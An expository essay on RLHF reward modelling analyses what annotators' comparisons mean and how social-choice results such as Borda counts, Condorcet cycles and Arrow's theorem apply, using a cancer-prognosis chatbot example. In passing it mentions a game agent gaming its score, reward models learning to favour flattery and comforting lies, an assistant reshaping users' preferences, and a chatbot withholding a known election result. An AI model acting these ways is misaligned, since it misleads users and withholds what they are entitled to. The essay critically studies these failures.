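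When annotators' judgments are evidence about facts, an accurate reward model predicts what knowledgeable people would say, so it is only as good as their knowledge. When the judgments are evidence of community opinion, an accurate reward model predicts what the community would think of answers it hasn't been polled on. Coyne classifies Anthropic's early work as treating judgments as evidence, because Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. On this reading, the crowdworkers' 63 percent agreement with Anthropic's researchers is not in itself a fault.

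On the authority view, annotators' choices count because of who the annotators are. A vote can settle a dispute even for people who still think the other side was right. Coyne doubts that a single annotator has this authority, but thinks a group could acquire it if it were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agreed to follow its decisions. Governments do something similar when they set up an independent agency and let it decide without interference. Disagreement is normal, since it is the reason for holding a vote, and how to count the votes becomes a question of fairness. Majority rule is the usual default. People who lose one vote can accept the result more easily if they have a chance of winning the next, but a group that always loses lacks that reason to accept it.

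An accurate reward model would predict how such a panel would vote on new answers, but a forecast of a vote does not normally bind anyone. The panel would also have to agree to count the model's predictions as its votes. InstructGPT's 40 contractors could not have served as such a panel, because they were chosen partly for agreeing with the researchers.

All three jobs require the annotator to have a view. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100, so the designers had no view from that person to extend, use as evidence or count as a vote.

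### A disputed medical answer

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father has pancreatic cancer that has spread to his liver, and asks what to expect. A blunt answer opens by saying that most people in his position die within a year. A gentle answer says that the illness is very serious and that doctors usually cannot cure it, suggests questions for his doctor, and offers to go through survival figures if she wants them. Both answers are true. Of 100 annotators, 60 prefer the gentle answer and 40 prefer the blunt one. A Bradley–Terry fit then gives the gentle answer a reward that is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, regardless of what the annotators' judgments were for.

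If the annotators' job was to extend the designers' policy to particular cases, the designers should check whether the policy covers this one. If it requires giving a prognosis to anyone who asks, the 60 misapplied it, and the designers should relabel the pair. A reward model that correctly predicted the annotators' choices would then be predicting a mistake. If the policy does not cover the case, the split shows where the designers need another rule.

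If the annotators were supplying evidence about a fact, that fact would need to be specified. It might be which answer leaves relatives better able to make decisions in the following weeks, which researchers could find out by following families up. Suppose each annotator independently has a 60 percent chance of picking the better answer, and neither answer was more likely to be better beforehand. A 60–40 vote for the gentle answer then gives odds of (0.6/0.4)^20, or about 3,300 to 1, that it is better. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, rests on the same reasoning. A fairly close vote would therefore be nearly conclusive, and the reward model's 60 percent would be far too low as the probability that the gentle answer is better.

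But people may mistake comfort for help. If each annotator has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the same vote favours the blunt answer by the same 3,300 to 1. The designers cannot tell from the labels whether annotators are more often right or wrong. Adding annotators doesn't help if they all share the same misconception, so who they are matters more than how many there are. Under the same assumptions, one person who is right 90 percent of the time should count for as much as five who are right 60 percent of the time, so a few experienced cancer nurses could outweigh many less reliable annotators. Coyne adds that people who are exposed to a harm often foresee it better than outsiders do, which is a reason to include families who have had such news.

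If the annotators were supplying evidence about public preferences, their 60–40 split is itself the finding. With 100 randomly chosen people, the margin of error is about ten points, so the true share could be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent. An accurate reward model would predict that 60 percent of people prefer the gentle answer. Training can still lead the chatbot to give almost everyone that answer, though the split doesn't imply that it should. Under the same assumptions as for the goldfish poems, with β at 0.1, the ideal policy writes the gentle answer 98 percent of the time.

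If the annotators had the authority to decide, the gentle answer won. The 40 who were outvoted might still object that a majority should not decide what they hear about their own families, and that it would be fairer to let each user choose. Coyne leaves the choice of voting rule to further moral argument.

Coyne recommends breaking annotation into separate questions and giving each one the kind of annotators and instructions that suit it:

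| Question | Job for annotators | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence about customers | No fact settles it, and the company has a claim over how its product talks |
| Is its advice about a medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | The designers know no more about it than the annotators |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Evidence about a community | The community's standards settle it |
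| Should it say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Authority | The decision affects the public, so the public should have a say |

Giving annotators the authority to decide how a chatbot behaves can lead it to withhold facts. In the election example, the winner is known, but a representative panel might still vote for a chatbot that refuses to name him.

In the cancer case, clinicians would check the survival figures and the company would choose the tone. But tone is hard to separate from substance, because it affects whether the woman takes in that her father is dying. The developers would also have to decide how to weigh accuracy against gentleness. Coyne concedes this, but replies that a single score already contains such a weighting, and that separate scores at least make the weights open to debate.

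### When a project mixes the jobs

Extension and authority are incompatible, because annotators whom the designers have selected for agreement, coached and overruled cannot also speak for the public. Extension and evidence usually require judging labels by different standards. The two are compatible only when the designers' own aim is to get the facts right or to follow the community, and then the designers should recruit people who can do that, whether or not they think like the designers. Evidence and authority can be combined, as in a jury, whose verdict people accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court picks jurors at random.

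Coyne names three ways projects go wrong. One is *self-defeat*, in which parts of a project work against each other. For example, a project meant to measure community standards might drop annotators who disagree with its designers. The project then treats minority opinions as noise. Coyne finds milder cases in the best-known projects. InstructGPT's researchers hired for agreement, but also asked applicants how well they could recognise speech that was sensitive for different groups, a skill that would qualify them as witnesses. Anthropic wanted its crowdworkers' own judgments, but discussed hard cases with them in a shared chat.

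*Fragmentation* happens when annotators don't know whose standard to apply. InstructGPT's instructions asked for answers that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One annotator might judge this by company policy, another by their own conscience, and a third by their guess at public opinion. The labels would then mix these standards and measure none of them well. Coyne suggests that this partly explains the low annotator agreement in the field. This is plausible, but testing it requires an experiment that gives different groups different instructions for the same pairs, and Coyne calls for work of this kind.

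*Misattribution* happens when a developer describes labels as the judgment of experts or the public while keeping control of the result. A company could then disown an answer that its own guidelines produced. Extension has the advantage of making the developer's responsibility clear.

### What an assistant should follow

Even when it is clear whose judgment counts, someone must decide what annotators are judging. They could judge whether an answer does what the user asked, gives the user what they want, or does them good, and an answer can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six things an AI system could follow: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values.

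Following instructions literally goes wrong quickly. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game circled collecting points and never finished the race. A system that follows intentions would understand what people mean, which is roughly what InstructGPT's developers wanted. Gabriel thinks trying to build such a system is worthwhile but not enough, because people can intend harm, or intend something because they have misunderstood their situation. A system that acts quickly will also face choices its user has formed no intention about.

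Revealed preferences are those an observer infers from behaviour. Behaviour is easy to record, and a system that learns from it can respond without waiting for orders. But many different reward functions fit any given behaviour, so the observer has to assume something about how rational people are. Everyday behaviour also gives little information about what people would want in an emergency. People sometimes want things that harm them, and some want to control or hurt others. Gabriel also cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less. If the woman spends her evenings reading about miracle cures, a system that follows her revealed preferences will find her more of them.

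RLHF avoids some of these objections, because an annotator who compares two answers to a smoker's question is not craving a cigarette and may choose more wisely than the smoker would. The objections are stronger when developers train on what users click. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment, since people may click on a link that does them no good and does not reflect their values. But low expectations can affect annotators too. An annotator who has only ever had hurried medical advice may be satisfied with a poor answer.

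Informed preferences are what a person would want if they were rational and knew the facts. They exclude mistakes that come from ignorance, but someone has to infer them, because observation alone cannot show what the person would want. They can also include cruelty or self-harm, because, as David Hume argued, good reasoning and full information are compatible with any aim. Some philosophers reply that a rational person must also have worthwhile aims, so nobody could rationally devote a life to counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which aims are worthwhile.

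A person's interests are what is good for them, whether or not they want it. Most people agree that these goods include health, security, education and relationships. It may be in the woman's interest to know how long her father is likely to live even if she would rather not hear it. But something can be in someone's interest without their being entitled to it. Stealing may be in someone's interest, and punishing an innocent person may be in a society's interest if it prevents a riot.

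Gabriel therefore favours values, meaning what an individual or society thinks the system morally ought to do. Moral principles can combine the other targets, for example by requiring a system to follow its user's wishes unless this would harm someone else. Gabriel accepts that people disagree about morality as much as about anything, and so looks for fair ways to choose principles without first settling which moral theory is true. One is to start from human rights, which people accept for different reasons. Another, from the philosopher John Rawls, is to ask which principles people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society.

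*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that this definition of values is too vague to use. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are only a means to something else. Developers could then ask annotators for their criteria as well as their choices. Some of the 40 might say that the woman deserves to be treated as someone who can cope, and some of the 60 might say that she should be able to decide how much to hear. A third answer might satisfy both groups, but developers couldn't learn that from the 60–40 split alone.

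Gabriel writes of human data in general that "AI cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices." Those choices show what people do and believe, and people can be mistaken. But Gabriel also accepts that in practice an AI system can only follow beliefs about value, and annotators' comparisons are one way to find out what those beliefs are.

### Choices, preferences and preferences about preferences

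RLHF takes a choice as a sign of a preference. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory in economics instead starts from choices and treats a preference ordering as a formal description of them, without reference to motives. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, objected to treating choice and preference as the same thing. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, summarise the distinction as one between "what do I want?" and "is X better than Y?". For example, an annotator may find a blunt answer better but pick a gentle one because it looks like what the employer wants.

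In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen later gave two reasons why the act of choosing matters. First, a person's preferences can depend on the process, including who makes the choice. Someone might pick the blunt answer for themselves but hesitate to pick it for a stranger. Second, people may have to choose before they have made up their minds. Annotators on a deadline routinely do this, sometimes on forms with no "undecided" option.

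Designers could give annotators that option, or ask them how sure they are, and both changes are easy to make. A more basic reply is that the chatbot, like the annotators, has to choose, because it must answer the woman's question even if no one has decided which answer is better. An unfinished judgment is then better than none, so long as the designers don't treat it as a firm one.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or values. For example, an annotator who prefers a blunt answer to one cancer question and a gentle answer to another may be following a simple rule, such as being blunt only when the patient asks for figures. This is another reason to test annotators' self-consistency with identical items.

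In his 1984 essay *Against Parsimony*, the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that people have preferences about their own preferences, which he called metapreferences. A man may enjoy flattery, for example, but wish he didn't. Bianchi, writing about the essay, explains that metapreferences show people can step back from what they want. Hirschman considered it a change of values when people change their tastes after such reflection. *Shifting Values* reports that he thought people can argue about values, even though, as the saying goes, there is no arguing about tastes.

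A comparison usually captures what annotators prefer, but not what they wish they preferred. An annotator who enjoys flattery but wishes he didn't may still pick the flattering answer, and the reward model will learn to score flattery highly. Designers could instead ask which answer annotators would be glad to have received a month later, or which they would want a friend to receive. But a preference about preferences should not always take priority. Someone may wish to stop enjoying an innocent pleasure only because their family disapproves of it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if preferences have several layers, it is unclear which one a system should follow. Collecting data on more layers gives designers more information, but they still have to decide which layer to follow.

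### Costs, rewards and preferences

Much of the mathematics of RLHF comes from control engineering, in which a designer defines a cost function, such as the energy a machine uses, and looks for the behaviour that minimises it. The function is stable, in that the same action in the same situation always gives the same number, and a best behaviour usually exists. A reward in reinforcement learning works the same way, except that the system tries to maximise it. Lambert and colleagues argue that RLHF carried these expectations over to human preferences, which lack that stability, and that models of human preferences, unlike most cost and reward functions, cannot identify a best behaviour.

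Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences* that papers on RLHF use the word "value" in two senses without always distinguishing them. In reinforcement learning, a value is an estimate of future reward, while in ethics it is something like honesty.

The difference matters most when training raises the score. If the objective is to minimize energy use, using less energy is an improvement by definition. Raising a reward model's score from 3 to 4 is an improvement only if preferences behave like a reward, which is one of the assumptions that Lambert and colleagues say RLHF inherited. They also ask whether training should treat instructions about healthcare, where a mistake can kill someone, the same way as food choices.

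An engineer can reply that it doesn't matter what annotators' judgments mean if the method works. Lambert and colleagues describe this as the prevailing attitude: a reward model is good if it helps with the task that follows. They suggest treating it as a target for optimisation instead of an accurate picture of human values. This defence is reasonable, since a method can work without a theory of what it optimises. But someone has to judge whether the finished chatbot is better. For InstructGPT, the main judges were annotators comparing answers, so evaluating it raised the same question about what their choices meant.

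A second reply is that RLHF is neutral. In 2018 Jan Leike and other DeepMind researchers claimed that training with learned reward models was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" if people gave enough feedback. Gabriel doubts that such methods can be entirely neutral. Maximising a reward fits utilitarian theories, which tell people to produce as much good as possible, more easily than theories of rights, which forbid some acts however much good they do. If honesty only adds points to a score, a comforting enough lie can score higher than the truth. Developers can add rules outside the score, but those rules do not come from annotators' comparisons.

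### What annotators believe about the agent

Annotators may be judging what the system will do next as well as the behavior in front of them, though the arguments so far assume they judge only the latter. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short route along the edge of a cliff or a longer one well away from it. An annotator who watches a perfect drive along the cliff may reasonably prefer it. But if the trained car cannot repeat that drive perfectly, the label may teach it to drive off the cliff, and it would have been better to prefer the longer route.

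They propose a formula for choices of this kind, which has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(route 1 over route 2) = σ(α·[A(route 1) − A(route 2)])

A(route) is the sum of the advantages of the actions along the route, with later actions counting for less. An action's advantage is how much better the agent would do by taking it and then acting as the annotator expects than by acting as expected from the start. α sets how reliably the annotator's choices follow the difference in A between two routes. Two annotators with identical values can therefore give opposite labels if one trusts the car more than the other does.

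In a simplified version, a safe move earns 0, and a risky move leads to a point where the agent either wins 10 or loses 10. The risky move is better only if the agent will go on to win more than half the time. For single moves, and under idealised conditions, Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from a mistaken belief:

J(trained policy) ≥ J(best achievable policy) − δ/(1 − γ)

J is a policy's expected total reward, and δ is how far the annotator's estimate of an action's worth differs from the ideal one. γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.99, the loss in J can be up to 100 times δ, so a small misjudgment could reduce the total reward a lot.

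They then simulated an agent crossing a seven-by-seven grid with two cliffs. When half of the agent's moves were random, labels that assumed a flawless agent led to an average return of −8.45, and labels that assumed the true error rate led to −7.36. When the agent was flawless, labels that correctly assumed so led to 7.92, and labels that assumed it would make errors led to 3.47. But with 10 percent random moves, labels that wrongly assumed a flawless agent led to a higher return (3.11) than labels that assumed the true error rate (1.47).

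In one experiment, some participants first watched a simulated car drive well, and others watched it drift across lanes and crash. All participants then compared pairs of legal drives, one faster and one more cautious. Those who had seen the crashes leaned more toward caution than those who had seen the good driving. The effect was small, with 46 people in each group, and neither group differed reliably from a third that had watched no video. The analysis included only answers that participants were extremely confident about.

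This theory was made for agents that act step by step. It applies less to a chatbot that writes one answer and stops, but it could still help explain the 60–40 split on the cancer question. An annotator may accept a blunt start if they expect the chatbot to handle the woman's next message well, but want a gentle one if they expect it to repeat grim statistics. Part of the split could then come from different expectations of the chatbot rather than different values.

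Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling annotators about the system's limits, or showing them its current behaviour as training goes on. They hold that the ideal labels are those that produce the best policy after training. An annotator who thinks the cliff route is better driving but marks the other one to keep the car safe is then acting as a teacher, and the label no longer shows which route the annotator thinks is better. Designers who want evidence of what annotators think would do better to ask for honest judgments of both routes and account for the car's limits separately.

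### Preferences or standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the broadest case against preferences as a goal in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. People have reasons for what they prefer, and a comparison doesn't record those reasons. Knowing that 60 people prefer the gentle answer does not tell us whether they would still prefer it if the patient's doctor were asking. The paper also argues that some options have no common scale, so a single score cannot represent how people judge them. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy at risk of poverty and moving to a rich country without political freedom may find that neither option is better and that they are not equally good either.

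A score can represent people's preferences in narrow settings such as grocery shopping or trip planning, where they weigh cost against quality without much trouble. This is harder for an assistant that helps the same person with everything for years, because people's preferences change as they learn, adapt to their circumstances or deliberately take up a new way of life. An assistant that follows their current preferences may also be led to change them, since people who want less are easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* raises the same worry that measuring only satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that has shaped what they want.

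Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role. A good assistant does not assume it knows what a person wants, helps with a hard choice without pretending that there is an obvious answer, respects the person's values even when a passing request conflicts with them, and refuses to harm others. In their view, RLHF already works partly in this way. Annotators usually say which answer follows the instructions better or is less harmful, rather than which they would enjoy. They are judging how good something is of its kind, which people can do even for things they don't want themselves, as when a vegetarian judges a steak recipe. On this view, what developers call human preferences are data about a standard.

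Their example of the difference is a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories. Most users might say they would enjoy it. Counting their answers would be a poor way to decide what the chatbot should do, though it would be a good way to find out what users enjoy.

People also disagree about what a good assistant is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards, and think they can agree on rules for a role more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. If people cannot agree and nobody else is at risk, they can use different assistants. This approach seems right for broad rules, such as a rule against helping someone hurt another person, but it helps less with close cases. All 100 annotators could agree that a medical assistant should be honest and kind, and still split 60 to 40 over which of two answers is better. A standard does rule out some reasons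 for a choice, such as liking longer answers, but developers still need people to judge examples to teach the standard to a model.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up the same critique, objecting that current methods treat preferences as uniform and unchanging. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still want developers to keep the comparisons. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so their choices carry information about both, and preferences can serve as "proxies for our values". This is also the best reply to Sen and Hirschman, because a choice can be hurried, or conflict with what the chooser would like to want, and still be useful evidence of what is good.

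The reply has a drawback, because evidence can be misleading. Suppose the developers train on the 60–40 vote, and a later study finds that families who read the gentle answer were unprepared when the patient died. Designers who treat labels as evidence about what helps families would have to lower the gentle answer's score, even if all 60 annotators who preferred it stood by their choice. The reward model's accuracy on those annotators' labels would then fall.

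## Mathematical results on what one score means when preferences conflict

A reward model turns annotators' choices into one number per answer. When people want different things, often no set of numbers matches all their choices, but fitting the model produces a set anyway. Several mathematical results describe what those numbers mean and what information they lose.

### What the fit recovers when its assumption is false

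Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gaps between scores add up, so the odds multiply. If annotators pick A over B at odds of 2 to 1, and B over C at 3 to 1, the model implies that they pick A over C at 6 to 1, but real annotators may not.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fit then finds the closest Bradley–Terry model to the observed choices. For one pair of answers, the distance between the model and the data is:

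p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here p is the share of annotators who picked the first answer, and q is the share that the scores predict. This is again the KL divergence, applied to a single choice, and it is zero when q equals p. The fit minimises the average divergence over all comparisons in the data, so the pairs that developers collect most often count most. The fitted scores will therefore predict one pair wrongly if that improves the predictions for other pairs enough to lower the average.

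Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly if the winning and losing answers come independently from two separate sources. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how much more likely the winners' source is to produce it than the losers' source is. A developer can arrange this by having a strong model write all the "chosen" answers and a weak model write all the "rejected" ones. The Bradley–Terry model would fit such data perfectly even if no person had compared the answers, so a good fit does not show that people share a ranking.

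### Five annotators and three answers

In the earlier example, a woman asks a chatbot about her father's pancreatic cancer. Answer A is gentle, answer B is blunt, and a new answer, C, gives only a survival figure. Five annotators each judge every pair of answers. Three rank them A, B, C. The other two want directness above all and rank them B, C, A.

As before, 60 percent of people prefer the gentle answer to the blunt one. The same 60 percent prefer it to the bare figure, and everyone prefers the blunt answer to the bare figure. The gentle answer is therefore the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the other answers. But the fitted scores are about 0 for the gentle answer, 0.3 for the blunt answer and −1.24 for the bare figure, so the reward model scores the blunt answer highest.

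| Choice | Annotators | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle (A) over blunt (B) | 60% | 42% |
| Gentle (A) over bare figure (C) | 60% | 78% |
| Blunt (B) over bare figure (C) | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, but each answer's total is right. The gentle answer wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each of the others, which adds up to 120, and the two predictions, 42 and 78, also add up to 120. This always happens. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted number of wins, and the penalty is smallest when the predicted and actual totals match:

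Σ σ(r(A) − r(other)) = Σ P(A over other)

Both sums run over all the other answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use this equation to prove that the fitted scores rank answers by their total wins. If answer A has a higher score than answer B, the model predicts that A beats each of the remaining answers more often than B does, and that A wins more than half of its comparisons with B. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's, and because predicted and actual totals match, A's actual total is higher too.

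The Borda count ranks options by their average share of wins. The blunt answer comes first, with an average of 0.7, because it wins every comparison with the bare figure. The gentle answer averages 0.6 and the bare figure 0.2.

The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is compared equally often, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. It covers what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning anything that influences annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or what standard they were applying.

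Training then enlarges the blunt answer's small lead. If the reference policy is equally likely to give each of the three answers and β is 0.1, the ideal policy gives the blunt answer about 95 percent of the time, although three of the five annotators preferred the gentle one. The reward model matches 67 percent of the annotators' choices, while the best possible predictor would match 73 percent. All five annotators were perfectly consistent, so careless labelling does not explain the difference. The limit of one number per answer does not explain it either, because any scores that rank the gentle answer first, the blunt answer second and the bare figure third would reach 73 percent.

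There is a case for the blunt answer, since it is everyone's first or second choice, while the gentle answer is two people's last choice. Someone looking for a compromise might well choose the Borda count on purpose. But if annotators are supposed to be voting, the developers should choose the voting rule and be able to defend it. Here the rule came with a formula they adopted for another reason.

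Like many voting rules, the Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences. If the three annotators who prefer the gentle answer falsely rank the blunt answer last, the blunt answer's share of wins falls to 0.4 and the bare figure's share rises to 0.5. The gentle answer then comes first with 0.6. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might do it.

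### How an unwanted answer can decide the winner

Nobody in the example ranks the bare figure first, and everybody prefers the blunt answer to it. But if the developers leave the bare figure out of the comparisons, the gentle answer comes first on the 60–40 vote between the remaining two. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy then goes back to giving the gentle answer 98 percent of the time, which almost completely reverses the chatbot's behaviour even though the annotators and their preferences are the same.

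Changing only how often the bare figure appears can change which answer comes first. Suppose the developers draw pairs at random from a pool in which the gentle and blunt answers are equally common. The blunt answer comes first if the bare figure makes up more than a fifth of the pool, and the gentle answer does if it makes up less.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a much smaller change is enough. Two equally large groups of users disagree about two answers, and raising a third answer's share of the sample from 2 to 4 percent reverses the ranking of the two. The effect persists even with unlimited data, and it applies to direct preference optimisation as well as to methods with a separate reward model.

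Shirali and colleagues also tried this on a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They used the answers to estimate separate scores for Republicans, Democrats and people who lean toward neither party. When all four possible replies were equally common in the comparisons, the third one ("C", one step short of "not at all likely") came first in the Borda ranking, although each group ranked it only second or third. A moderate change in how often each reply appeared put a different reply first. The survey answers are real, but the researchers calculated the comparisons from a model of how people choose, and they picked the question to show this effect.

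In RLHF, the compared answers usually come from the model being trained or an earlier version of it, so the comparisons change as the model does. In the cancer example, the trained policy would almost never write the bare figure, so if the developers collected new comparisons from it, nearly all the informative ones would be between the gentle and blunt answers. The new reward model would then rank the gentle answer first. A developer who saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that the annotators had changed their minds.

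Developers can partly fix this by deciding which answers should count as alternatives and weighting the comparisons accordingly. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes work from 2025 in which a suitable reweighting makes the fit robust to clones, meaning near-copies of an answer. But no weighting is neutral, because someone still has to decide whether a bare survival figure is a realistic alternative that should affect the choice between the other two answers.

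### What the score loses about strength of feeling

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that an answer's Borda count equals the share of other answers that an annotator thinks are worse, averaged over annotators. Three of the five annotators put the gentle answer above both others and two put it below both, so its score is 3/5, or 0.6. The score therefore depends on where each person ranks an answer, not on how strongly they prefer it.

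Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college in the United States. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, government aid for low-income students. If 80 users in 100 find the information a minor nuisance and 20 need it to pay for college, the comparisons favor leaving it out by 80 to 20, and training makes the chatbot mention the grants less.

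Averaging the benefits could give the opposite result. Suppose each well-off user loses 1 point from reading about the grants and each poor user gains 20. The average effect is a gain of 3.2 points. If each poor user gains only 2 points, the average is a loss of 0.4. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so no algorithm could use them to tell which case is real. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this impossibility in general. Even when the majority agrees with the average on every pair, the fitted scores can rank the answers in a different order.

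The fitted scores and the average benefits put answers in the same order if people's judgments differ from the average only by random amounts that are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. This assumption describes tired or hurried annotators reasonably well, but it fits the Pell Grant case poorly because there a particular group cares about a particular kind of answer.

Ignoring the strength of preferences can also favour answers that nobody likes much. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equal-sized groups judging summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Short and long summaries each satisfy people more on average, but the standard fit ranks medium summaries first because they win slightly more than half (about 50.3 percent) of their comparisons with each of the others. *The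 Sign Estimator* finds more generally that the standard fit can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

Giving more weight to stronger preferences is not always an improvement. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging over people also requires a unit for comparing one person's annoyance with another's need, but there is no agreed unit, and the 20 points in the Pell Grant example were made up. The Borda count avoids this problem by giving everyone's ranking the same weight.

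### Cycles in majority preferences

The majority's preferences formed a ranking in the five-annotator example, but they don't always. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The group's preferences form a Condorcet cycle even though each annotator has an ordinary ranking.

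No set of scores can represent this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, since each wins half of its comparisons. It would give the same scores if every annotator were indifferent. An ideal policy trained from a uniform reference would give each answer a third of the time. That may be fair, but the scores don't show that two thirds of people would have preferred a particular other answer each time.

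Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if there are no ties, some set of scores puts the majority's choice ahead in every pair exactly when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. The Bradley–Terry fit may not find those scores, as the cancer example shows. In a simulation with three answers, about 6 percent of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produced a cycle.

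With more answers, cycles become almost certain. The proof assumes that every annotator has a strict ranking of all the answers, that there are at least three annotators, and that each draws a ranking at random, independently of the others. In one version all rankings are equally likely. In the other, called the Luce model, each answer has a weight, and answers with larger weights tend to rank higher, but the weights have to stay within fixed limits. In both versions:

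P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁·e^(−c₂n)

Here n is the number of answers and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The simplest case shows why. If three annotators rank three answers at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. Thirty answers can be split into ten separate trios, so the chance that at least one forms a cycle is 44 percent. With 120 answers, it is 90 percent. A chatbot can give far more answers than that to almost any prompt.

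Liu and colleagues' assumptions do not support a conclusion as strong as theirs, that reward models will fail to capture human preferences. When all rankings are equally likely, the population is evenly split on every pair. Under the Luce model, the share of the population that prefers one answer to another is the first answer's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The whole population has no cycle in either case. Cycles appear because only a few annotators vote, much as ten tosses of a fair coin usually do not give exactly five heads. Given enough annotators, a reward model could represent either population perfectly.

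Reward models face a harder problem when lasting disagreements form a cycle in the population itself, and the theorem does not establish how common these cycles are. They may be rare for some kinds of disagreement. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority preferences cannot cycle if the number of voters is odd, the options lie along a line, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their own ideal. Preferences about length may often fit this pattern, and length was the most common cause of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified. But when people weigh length against accuracy and tone, Black's result no longer rules out cycles.

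A cycle also need not affect the best answer. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them, so a developer who only wants the best answer can ignore the cycle. Under their assumptions, however, an answer that beats all others (a Condorcet winner) becomes unlikely as the number of answers, n, grows. With three annotators, its probability shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many answers make a winner about ten times less likely. They use this result to argue for a game-based alternative to reward models.

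### Arrow's theorem and the axioms that reward fitting breaks

Developers might hope to avoid these problems with a better way of combining rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method can meet four modest conditions when there are at least three options:

- The method produces a group ranking whatever rankings the individuals have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
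- The group's order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

Majority voting on each pair meets the last three conditions but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Letting one annotator decide everything meets the first three. The Borda count always produces a ranking, but it breaks the third condition (independence of irrelevant alternatives) because the bare figure can change the order of the gentle and blunt answers. A standard Bradley–Terry fit breaks this condition in the same way.

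It is debatable whether the bare figure is irrelevant. Two annotators prefer even the bare figure to the gentle answer, which suggests that they strongly dislike the gentle answer. None of the other three ranks the blunt answer below the bare figure. A rule that ignores the bare figure discards this information. But the rankings are only weak evidence of how strong the preferences are, and that evidence depends on which third answer the developers happened to include.

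Arrow's theorem also has a limited scope. It rules out a method that works for every possible set of rankings, but a method can still work well for the preferences people actually have. It covers only methods that use rankings alone, so a method that also used information about how much people care could avoid the result, if there were a good way to collect that information. People who treat their judgments as evidence about a fact may have no reason to insist on Arrow's conditions, since they want the method most likely to find the truth.

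*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction. Fitting a statistical model makes sense if annotators are making noisy guesses about a common truth. If they legitimately disagree, Ge and colleagues think it is better to judge the procedure for learning scores by axioms, which are properties that any acceptable voting rule should have. One axiom, Pareto optimality, requires that if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. The other, pairwise majority consistency, requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can represent that ranking, the scores follow it.

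The cancer example violates the second axiom because the majority ranks the answers gentle, blunt, bare figure, and the fit swaps the first two. The fit does satisfy Pareto optimality, since it scores the blunt answer above the bare figure, as everyone prefers. When annotators judge all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit that can give each answer any score always respects unanimous preferences, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda count.

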